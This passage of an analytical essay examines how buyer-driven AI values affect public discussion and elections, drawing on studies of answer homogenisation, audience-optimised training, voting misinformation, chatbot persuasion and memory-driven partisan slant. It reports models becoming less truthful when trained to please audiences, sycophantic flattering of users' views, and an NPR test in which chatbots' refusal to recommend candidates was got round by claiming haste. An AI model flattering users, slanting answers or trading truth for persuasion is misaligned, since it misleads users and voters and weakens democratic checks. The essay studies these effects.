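Longer use could have effects that these short conversations can't reveal. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to explore what happens when everyone has an assistant that learns their values. They assume that the assistant pulls its user towards its picture of him, which is always somewhat out of date. Suppose that circumstances change at a steady speed v. Let α be the strength of the assistant's pull, λ the speed at which it updates its picture, and w_learn the speed at which the user learns from experience. In the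 long run the user's values lag behind circumstances by

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w_learn)

With Tomašev and colleagues' default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w_learn = 0.05), the lag is 40v. It would be 20v without the assistant's pull, and 24v if the assistant updated five times as fast. Sycophancy makes the problem harder to escape in this model, because users don't notice that the assistant's picture of them is out of date and keep relying on it.

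This derivation assumes the pull towards the past and is not based on observations of people. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbots moved people away from their initial leanings. The derivation is mainly useful for identifying what to look for in long-term studies, namely whether people with personalised assistants become slower to change their minds when the facts change.

### The same answer for everyone

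A model can also weaken public discussion by giving millions of people nearly the same answer, even if the answer is good. Suppose two people estimate how many jobs a new factory will bring, and the true number is 100. One guesses 80 and the other 120, so their average is right. Then both consult the same model and guess 115. Each is now closer to the truth, but their average is off by 15.

The general rule is the diversity prediction theorem, which Tomašev and colleagues also use:

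error of the average guess = average error of the individual guesses − diversity of the guesses

Here the errors are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the average guess. Before the two people consulted the model, the error of their average was 400 − 400 = 0. Afterwards it was 225 − 0 = 225. Each of them had good reason to use the model, and only someone who relied on their combined judgement was worse off. If the model had told them both 100, nobody would have been worse off. Identical answers do most harm when they are wrong, or when there is no single right answer and people benefit from having many to choose from.

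Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that short stories people wrote with help from generative AI were individually better but more like one another. A writer who wants a good story has no reason to give up the help, even though readers get a narrower range of stories.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether different models also resemble one another. A market with many suppliers offers buyers little variety if their models all give the same answers. The study gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real use, such as a motto for a social media page, and scored the similarity of the answers. Scores near 1 meant that texts had almost the same meaning. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote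 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, and people might also give similar answers.

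Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test of metaphors for time with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. They also found a long tail of rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. They argue that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim that models are as varied as people.

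They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Sameness therefore depends at least partly on a model's dispositions rather than its ability, so it passes the test for an effect of model values. Users could in principle get variety by asking for it, but a user who wants one metaphor and gets a good one doesn't see that many others got the same one, so he has no reason to complain or switch models.

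Training on users' approval may make this worse. Jiang and colleagues found that the systems used to score answers in training matched people's ratings less well when people disagreed about which of several good answers was best. They suggest that current methods assume a single standard of quality. Training a model towards one standard will tend to remove answers that a minority would have liked best. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence from several fields and warns that models may also standardise how people write and reason as more people rely on the same systems.

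### Falsehood that wins attention

Some buyers, such as advertisers and campaign managers, want a model to write for an audience. They may do better with a model that stretches the truth, and the readers are third parties. *Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University, tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less truthful as a side effect.

El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A larger model, GPT-4o mini, simulated 20 audience members with different biographies. For each item, it wrote each member's thoughts on two messages and then picked the one that member preferred.

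El and Zou trained the models in two ways. One method kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to produce more like it. The other also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, and generally won over the audience more often. They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new items, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for claims that misrepresented the product or the facts. The table gives the results for the method that used comments. A share of 50% would mean that training made no difference to the model's appeal.

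| Setting and model | Share won against untrained version | Misleading before training | Misleading after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
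| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The relative changes sound more alarming than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, but this meant about three more false posts in every hundred. Some of the falsehoods were also small, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. Llama produced about one more misleading sales pitch in every 300. That increase could easily be noise, since GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times and its results for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%.

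Small percentages still matter when models write millions of messages. If an extra 3% of a million posts are false, that adds 30,000 false posts. El and Zou also found these increases even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% with Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% with Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts rose from 1.6% to 1.9% with Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% with Llama. Whether populism belongs on this list is debatable, because a speech that attacks an elite may be divisive and still accurate.

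Llama's posts, however, became both more popular and more accurate under both training methods. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Populism and misleading sales claims still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. False claims in posts fell in three of the four combinations of model and method, and rose by 77% in the fourth. The pressure towards falsehood therefore depends on what the audience likes, and an audience that dislikes falsehood could make a model more truthful.

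Real people judged only Llama's sales pitches. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated buyers, but the participants were asked only which pitch made them more likely to buy. Nobody tested whether they would punish a false claim after discovering it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can use outside knowledge to penalise invented facts.

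Writers who compete for attention can fall into a trap like the one on campus. Each trained model had an advantage over an untrained rival. If two competing influencers both train their models, each loses much of that advantage, and readers get more false claims from both. The influencers might prefer that neither had done it, but neither can safely stop alone because the other may continue, just as a student's classmates may stay on Instagram after she leaves.

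A developer can refuse to let customers train its models for some purposes. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material through OpenAI's service, its checks blocked the job. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for sales or for engagement on social media. Such checks don't apply to open-weight models like Qwen and Llama.

### Corrections and common ground

Models can also improve public discussion for people who don't use them. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study by Costello and co-authors (2024) in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If a man stops believing that a vaccine contains microchips, his relatives no longer hear the claim from him, and some of them may get vaccinated.

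The improvement in accuracy that Conlon and Schwardmann found would have similar benefits if it also occurred on public questions. They also found that people who started on opposite sides ended up with closer views, although they never talked to one another. This is indirect evidence that models can help people find common ground. A model that drafted a proposal acceptable to both sides of a planning dispute would help them do so more directly, and residents who attended none of the meetings would benefit too.

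Competition can supply some of these benefits without anyone intending it. Buyers want accurate answers for their own reasons, and an accurate answer about a medicine or a tax rule is still useful when its reader repeats it to a friend. To that extent, serving buyers also improves public discussion, as Pigou's householder lights the street by lighting his own door. The candid model could even have the $3 advantage in the example among people who mostly use a chatbot for practical decisions.

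Buyers' choices are likely to conflict most with other people's interests when a correction is unwelcome. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory may benefit others greatly by talking to a model that disputes it, but people tend to choose chatbots that endorse their views and to regard the others as biased. He may still encounter the correction if he chose the model for another reason, such as its help with spreadsheets. A developer can therefore make its model somewhat candid without losing him, as long as the rest of the product is good enough. It has less room for candour if rival models are equally useful and more flattering.

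### What experiments on individuals miss

All the experiments with people described here measure a chatbot's effect on its users by comparing people who talk to one kind of chatbot with people who talk to another kind or to none. This design can't detect an effect on discussion as a whole, because people in both groups live in the same country and read the same posts. If agreeable models made everyone's news a little less accurate, the control group would be misinformed too, and the comparison would show no difference.

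To estimate the damage per user, which the example sets at $10, researchers would need to compare whole communities. They could give different models to different campuses or towns and then test what people know, including those who use no chatbot. They could also check whether local arguments become more or less varied, and whether false claims spread further before someone corrects them. Bursztyn and colleagues took a step in this direction by asking students about their whole campus, though they measured what students wanted, not what they knew. Until researchers make such comparisons with chatbots, we can't tell whether the models people now buy help or harm public discussion overall.

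## Influence on elections

An election turns public debate into a decision that binds everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. A customer who dislikes a model can switch to another, but landlords and tenants can't opt out of a rent-control law.

People who lose an election are bound by a result they opposed, but they have a reason to accept it because their votes counted as much as anyone else's. Being outvoted is therefore not a wrong in itself, so a complaint about AI models has to concern how the models affect votes, not simply who wins.

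### Equal votes and unequal purchases

People with more money have more votes in the market that Fetter called a democracy. That matters less when each buyer's choice mainly determines what he gets. The richest person in the country has one vote in an election because the result governs other people as much as him.

If buyers shape models' political dispositions, and these dispositions change how some users vote, then spending on AI brings influence over laws that also apply to people who spent nothing. A bank with 10,000 subscriptions can press a developer to change how its model discusses bank regulation, but a pensioner without a subscription has no such power. The buyers don't have to be citizens of the country holding the election. For example, customers in the United States may be the main influence on the values of a chatbot that Canadians consult about their own election.

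A critic can reply that equal votes have never meant equal influence. Newspaper owners and large donors sway more votes than most people do, and democracies tolerate this, though many limit campaign spending. So an argument from political equality can't rule out every influence that money buys. The argument is stronger when the influence is large, when voters don't notice it, or when opponents have no chance to answer it. How strongly it applies to AI models depends on whether they misinform people about how to vote, slant their answers about candidates, or persuade voters for a campaign.

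### Wrong information about how to vote

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search features. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the answers given in October about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline.

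The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting procedures, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's fourth congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, which lets software send questions directly to a model, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The researchers answered that they had compared the API with Claude's website and found similar results. Because that comparison was internal, the figure for Claude remains somewhat uncertain.

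Many of the mistakes AI models make when answering voters' questions come from stale information or lack of ability, and changing the models' values wouldn't remove them. But a model's dispositions also matter, because they affect whether it answers confidently or sends the voter to an official source.

Buyers have a reason to want correct answers, since someone who misses a deadline loses his vote. But he may discover the mistake too late, and he probably chose the chatbot for its help with other things. The errors are likely to have little effect on the result if they affect each party's supporters equally. If wrong deadlines stop 1,000 supporters of each of two parties from voting, the margin stays the same, although 2,000 people could not vote. The margin would change if the errors were concentrated among groups who favour one side, such as first-time voters.

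### Persuasion for campaigns

A campaign can also instruct a model to persuade people. In December 2025, the journals *Nature* and *Science* published large studies of how well this works. In the *Nature* study, chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In the United States, the conversation lasted three rounds of messages. The table combines results from *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) with what David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told AFP (*Studies*, 2025).

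| Election | Participants | Shift among voters who favoured the other side | Share who said they would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | more than 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump | about 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points | about 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points | about 1 in 10 |

For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. About a third of the chatbots' effect in the United States remained a month later. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries, those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Rand thinks the models were reproducing patterns in their training data.

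In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a model persuasive by having 19 models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT‑4o remained.

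Supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people worry about, added less than half a point on average. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
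| Open models: choosing the reply that another model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models: imitating conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Llama‑3.1‑405B: instruction to make up information | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

The last row suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. A campaign that cares only about persuasion could therefore spread falsehoods without meaning to, much as training for votes made El and Zou's models less truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. In those settings, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation,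 nearly 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, it made fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would hear six or seven false claims instead of about one.

Other experiments have not found a clear advantage for conversation with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people that found no evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the *Science* study, however, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. The studies gave the models different instructions and compared them with different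 material, so the size of the advantage over existing campaign methods remains uncertain.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint covering 18,978 text conversations, compared how much AI and humans changed listeners' opinions on British policy issues. Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. AI beat the public by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had picked the issues and researched them in advance.

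The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. They showed no statistically clear improvement, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead of them. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver.

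When the researchers contacted participants again, after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. A single conversation in January would therefore have little effect on a vote in November, but one in the last week of a campaign might matter.

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change how they vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found, in two studies with 14,779 British adults, that conversations with AI made people more likely to take actions such as signing a real petition. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that the effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, so a campaign can't assume that the arguments that change opinions most will also change votes.

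The biggest obstacle for a campaign may be getting people to talk to its chatbot. Participants in these experiments were paid. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, said in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) that it will be very hard to persuade people to engage with such chatbots outside an experiment. This is a good reason to doubt that campaign chatbots will soon transform elections, but it applies much less to the assistants that people already consult.

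### ChatGPT and the 2026 midterms

About one in five American voters said in September 2026 that they consulted chatbots about elections and voting, with similar rates in both parties, according to a survey reported in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). A graphic designer in West Virginia spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which he called "a people pleaser" that responds positively to whatever its user leans towards.

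Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested whether ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations changes the partisan slant of its answers. Between 31 October and 3 November, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races let the researchers send questions through their ChatGPT accounts. The researchers asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the repeats showed how much its answers vary under the same memory setting. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). The models were not told whether memory had been on.

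Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Answers to Democrats moved 0.11 towards their side and answers to Republicans moved 0.08 towards theirs, though the Republican shift was not statistically clear by itself. Together, the shifts pulled the answers given to the two parties 0.19 standard deviations apart. These effects are small. With memory, an answer was at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time, but at least a point further away 14% of the time.

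A user would have had trouble noticing the difference. The tone towards each candidate and the political leaning of the sites ChatGPT cited didn't change. But for Democrats, memory cut the share of answers that listed the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to people who asked how to vote.

Princeton CITP repeated the audit with 167 users between 11 and 14 November, after the election, this time asking ChatGPT whom the users should have voted for. ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Half of those answers came with memory on and half with it off, so the recommendations did not depend on what ChatGPT had stored about the user. The pull towards the user's own party was slightly weaker, at 0.08 standard deviations, and fell just short of statistical significance. Both audits are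 preliminary.

The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT became less restrained because the election was over or because the question was in the past tense. Either way, its earlier restraint was a disposition that could change within days, while its capabilities presumably stayed much the same.

The audits also suggest that ChatGPT's answers slanted the same way for all users. On news questions that the researchers asked in both rounds, answers averaged about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT was biased, since an accurate account of a governing party's failures favours its opponents, and the AI judges may have had their own slant. Comparing answers with memory on and off is more reliable, because any constant error by the judges would affect both sets.

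NPR found that chatbots' refusals to recommend candidates are easy to get round. All five chatbots its reporters tested declined at first, but all except Google's Gemini supplied a list when a supposed voter said he was in a hurry and wanted a quick one. The lists matched political preferences the user had stated, so they are weak evidence that the chatbots were steering anyone. A voter who asks for the candidates most opposed to gun control and gets an accurate list has received help with a decision he had already largely made.

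### How many votes could move

Nobody has measured how many votes ordinary chatbots change, but we can work out how large a shift would matter. Let s be the share of voters who consult a model, and r the net share of those users who switch to the candidate it favours. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so

change in margin = 2 × s × r

If 20% of voters consult a model and a net 1% of them switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 2 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. In an election with ten million voters, 20,000 people switch and the margin changes by 40,000 votes. Most elections aren't that close, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million.

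The 20% comes from the September survey. Princeton CITP notes that other surveys put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on how the question is asked. With the same 1%, the shift would be between 0.16 and 0.8 points.

The 1% is an assumption, but the *Nature* study allows a rough check. If half of a chatbot's users start out against the candidate it favours, and 1 in 25 of those switch, as in the American experiment, then 2% of all users switch. If only a third of the switches last until election day, about 0.67% remain, and the margin moves by roughly 0.27 points. This calculation describes a chatbot that openly campaigns in one conversation. An ordinary assistant with a slight slant would have a weaker effect each time, but it might discuss politics with the same voter every week for a year. No experiment has yet shown whether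 such small effects add up or quickly fade.

### When opposite slants cancel

The estimate assumes that the model moves users in one direction. If it pushes each user towards the party they already support, the votes may cancel out. Suppose users who support party A and users who support party B each make up 10% of voters. A common slant towards A that wins over 2% of B's users moves the margin by 0.4 points, as before. A personalised slant might keep 2% of each party's users from switching parties. Each party then keeps an extra 0.2% of voters, and the margin doesn't change.

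The effects of agreeable chatbots on the two sides cancel out only if both sides' supporters have equal reason to reconsider. Suppose A's candidate turns out to have taken bribes. Without chatbots, 5% of A's supporters would switch to B, and 1% of B's would switch to A. An agreeable chatbot reassures users about their own side, so half of those who would have switched stay loyal.

| | Users' share of voters | Would have defected | Defections prevented | Votes kept, as a share of all voters |
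|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 10% | 5% | half | 0.25% |
| Party B | 10% | 1% | half | 0.05% |

A keeps 0.20% more of the electorate than B, so the margin moves 0.4 points in A's favour. The chatbot treated both parties' supporters the same way, yet it helped the corrupt candidate as much as a common slant would have. Elections punish bad candidates partly because some of their own supporters desert them, and a model that tells people what they want to hear weakens that check.

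Even when the votes cancel out, the country may end up more divided. The Princeton audits measured ChatGPT's answers, not their effect on people's opinions, but the earlier experiments found that people became more extreme and more certain after talking with chatbots that endorsed their views. If supporters of both parties become surer that they are right, each side will find it harder to accept losing and to compromise afterwards, which also affects people who don't use chatbots.

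Buyers' choices affect a slant towards one party differently from a slant towards each user's own side. A model that favours one party annoys the other party's supporters if they notice, and they can leave. An obvious slant may also make a model less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economic policy when they thought it was politically biased. But customers can't react to a one-party slant that they don't notice, and many of them like a slant towards their own side. I therefore expect competition to reduce open favouritism and encourage personalised slant. Openly partisan chatbots would have much the same effect as personalised slant if Democrats chose one and Republicans another. Competition thus gives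 election results some protection against a one-sided model, but it does little to stop models from hardening the division between voters.

### Rival persuaders

Defenders of buyer choice can argue that persuading voters is ordinary political speech. Candidates, newspapers and neighbours have long done it, and an honest argument doesn't wrong the people it convinces. The experiments partly support this defence, because the chatbots were mostly polite and relied on evidence.

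The defence is weaker when listeners can't tell whether the evidence is true. In experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Human advocates also mislead people, so AI persuasion should be compared with the human persuasion it would replace. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Whether AI makes campaign claims more or less accurate therefore depends largely on which model a campaign chooses, and a campaign has little reason to pay extra for accuracy that its audience can't detect.

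The second part of the defence is that rival persuaders balance out. If both campaigns use equally good models on the same voters, neither gains an advantage. Cheap AI might even make elections fairer, because a small campaign that can't afford canvassers could afford a chatbot. In the *Science* study, a small open model, Llama‑3.1‑8B, moved opinion by about 6 points. With a second model choosing its most persuasive replies, it moved opinion by about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT‑4o. The same result means that a developer's refusal to serve campaigns protects voters only if campaigns can't get a similarly persuasive model elsewhere.

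Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides can use a model, its developer could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Suppose two parties rent the same model, and it argues well for one party's immigration policy but poorly for the other's. If another supplier offers an equally good model, the second party can switch, and competition corrects the problem. If the best model is well ahead of the rest, the party has to accept the handicap or use a weaker model, and the voters bound by the result have no part in that transaction.

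Balanced persuasion can also leave the public worse informed. Like the influencers who both train their models, rival campaigns may offset each other's gains in votes while still spreading false claims. One voter may end up believing six false claims about the first candidate and another voter six about the second, even though the margin is the same as if both campaigns had kept to the truth.

Campaigns also can't easily answer what an assistant tells a voter in private. When a television advertisement misrepresents a candidate, his campaign can see it and respond the next day. The Princeton researchers had to recruit users and install software in their browsers to find out what ChatGPT was telling people about the Senate races. Campaigns can compete indirectly by publishing material written so that chatbots will pick it up and repeat it. But Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy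 institute that works on elections, told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may then reflect who worked hardest to get their material into it.

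## Ways of making developers and buyers bear the cost

Competition gives fraud victims, readers of false posts and outvoted voters little influence over the models that affect them. Korinek and Balwit expect that aligning AI systems with these people's interests will generally require outside intervention, through social norms, laws, markets or the architecture of the technology. Five possible remedies are private bargains, liability in court, taxes, prohibitions, and limits that developers set for themselves. Each works only if someone knows enough about the harm, but they differ in who must know and how much.

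### Private bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it can often settle the matter themselves. In one of his examples, an English court case, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. The court ruled for the doctor, but Coase pointed out that the confectioner could still have paid him to put up with the noise. If the court had ruled for the confectioner, the doctor could have paid him to stop.

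The same reasoning applies to models A and B. A is worth $3 a month more than B to its buyer, and we can suppose that all $10 of damage falls on one woman. If the law lets her veto A, the buyer would have to pay her at least $10 for permission. That is more than A's advantage, so he takes B. If the law lets him use A, she can offer him $5 to switch, and both gain. He ends up with B under either rule, and the law affects only who pays. If A cost her just $2, he would end up with A under either rule.

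This works only if the two parties can find each other, agree and enforce the deal at almost no cost. Krier notes that Coase meant this condition as a theoretical benchmark, but thinks AI could bring the world much closer to it because personal agents could do the bargaining. The agent of a parent whose child has asthma would set a price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and each truck's agent would pay it or take another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and quote a factory a single price for its extra smoke.

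This method would suit some disputes about model values. Suppose a landlord saves $30 a month by using a chatbot that discourages tenants from asking for repairs. If each of his 50 tenants would pay $1 a month for a more candid one, their agents could offer him $40 a month to switch, and both sides would be better off. The parties know one another, the effect is easy to describe, and the lease gives them a way to enforce the deal.

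Krier acknowledges that somebody must first decide who starts with which right, and he leaves that decision to existing law and democratic politics. The choice matters even when bargaining is easy, since a poor farmer may sell a rich factory the right to pollute simply because he needs the cash. By the same logic, poor people would accept the least money for being exposed to a careless model.

One person can also hold up a deal by demanding an absurd price. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns the entries into one offer. He argues that owners do best by answering honestly, since asking too much may make the deal fail. But this depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose everyone gets the highest amount that any owner enters, and the builder would pay up to $1,000 per home. An owner who would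 accept $600 can enter $900 and get $300 more than her minimum, if she guesses correctly that the builder would pay that much.

Krier also accepts that nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen, and he says stopping the terrorist is the state's job. The same is true of an ordinary fraudster, because his victim doesn't know beforehand that he will choose her, and a right to be paid for not committing fraud would attract more fraudsters.

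Public discussion presents a different problem because it is a public good. Daniel and his ten million compatriots would each be $7 a month better off if they all gave up the agreeable model. Suppose their agents draw up a contract that binds the signatories to the candid model once nine people in ten have signed. The remaining tenth still do some damage, so each signatory ends up $1 a month worse off than if everyone had signed. Each person who refuses keeps the $3 pleasure of his agreeable model, so he ends up $2 better off than if everyone had signed. If Daniel's agent serves him loyally, it will therefore try to keep him out of the contract and rely on enough others to sign.

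Making negotiation easier doesn't remove the temptation to pretend not to care about a public good and let others pay for it. Krier treats people's unwillingness to fund a local park as a failure to find each other and agree terms, and he hopes that agents will eventually pay for national public goods. But he does not explain how agents would stop people from pretending not to care. Elections raise a problem of principle, because a market in political influence would give rich people more of it. Krier reserves some community decisions for a separate procedure in which everyone has an equal vote, which suggests that he would not let willingness to pay decide elections.

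The agents may also be less helpful than he expects. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) predicts that agents will reduce the cost of searching and contracting but may also cause congestion and make prices harder to see, and it leaves the net effect on welfare as an open question. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) doubts that the usual ways of keeping a human agent loyal, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software that acts very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret. A developer would also have a conflict of interest if its own agent negotiated with outsiders over the harm its models do.

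### Liability

Under a liability rule, a court orders whoever is responsible for a harm to compensate the victim. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm. Victims bring proof of what they lost, so nobody has to estimate in advance how much damage each model does.

In the example with a million borderline requests, answering them all costs victims $2 million a month, while refusing costs harmless users about $1 million. A developer that had to pay the $2 million would refuse, since it couldn't recover more than about $1 million from its users. If the model's help caused only $400,000 of harm, the developer would answer. It would make the right decision both times without instructions from a regulator.

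But victims often can't discover which model a criminal used. If only one in four does, the developer pays $500,000 and lets the model keep answering. A court could correct for this by quadrupling damages in successful cases, provided it knew how many victims never sue.

Proving that the model made a difference is harder still. Suppose 20 of the 100 harmful users would have succeeded without the model and 30 succeed with it. Nobody can tell which ten of the 30 victims would otherwise have escaped. Each has a one-in-three chance of being among those ten, so a court that asks whether the model more likely than not made the difference will reject every claim. A court that compensates all 30 in full will charge the developer $6 million for $2 million of harm. Awarding each victim a third of her loss would produce the right total, but it requires the kind of estimate that was hard to get from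 the biology trial. The developer can also argue that the criminal would have found another willing supplier, which is often true under weakest-link protection.

In the United States, a victim usually also has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants developers to face strict liability, under which they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already applies strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, because these activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people are careful.

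Some harms would exceed everything a developer owns. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected damage of $10 million. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $100,000, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to hear a lawsuit.

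Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes adding this missing liability, as punitive damages, to what developers owe for smaller accidents. Suppose the flaw that could cause the catastrophe also has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $1 million. If a court added $99 million to the damages for that accident, the developer's average cost would rise by $9.9 million, the amount that bankruptcy would have spared it.

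The court would need to estimate the probability of a disaster that hasn't happened, and experts disagree about such probabilities by many orders of magnitude. The developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. A reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts this objection and recommends setting the damages according to how closely the two risks are correlated. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk by Weil adds to his scheme a requirement that developers carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. That would at least ensure some money was available. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, defends the scheme against three critics who think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place.

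The European Union has made such claims easier in some respects. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim has to show a defect but not negligence, and anyone who suffers a covered harm can claim, so a bystander has the same right as a customer. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows it is likely. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the developer's liability.

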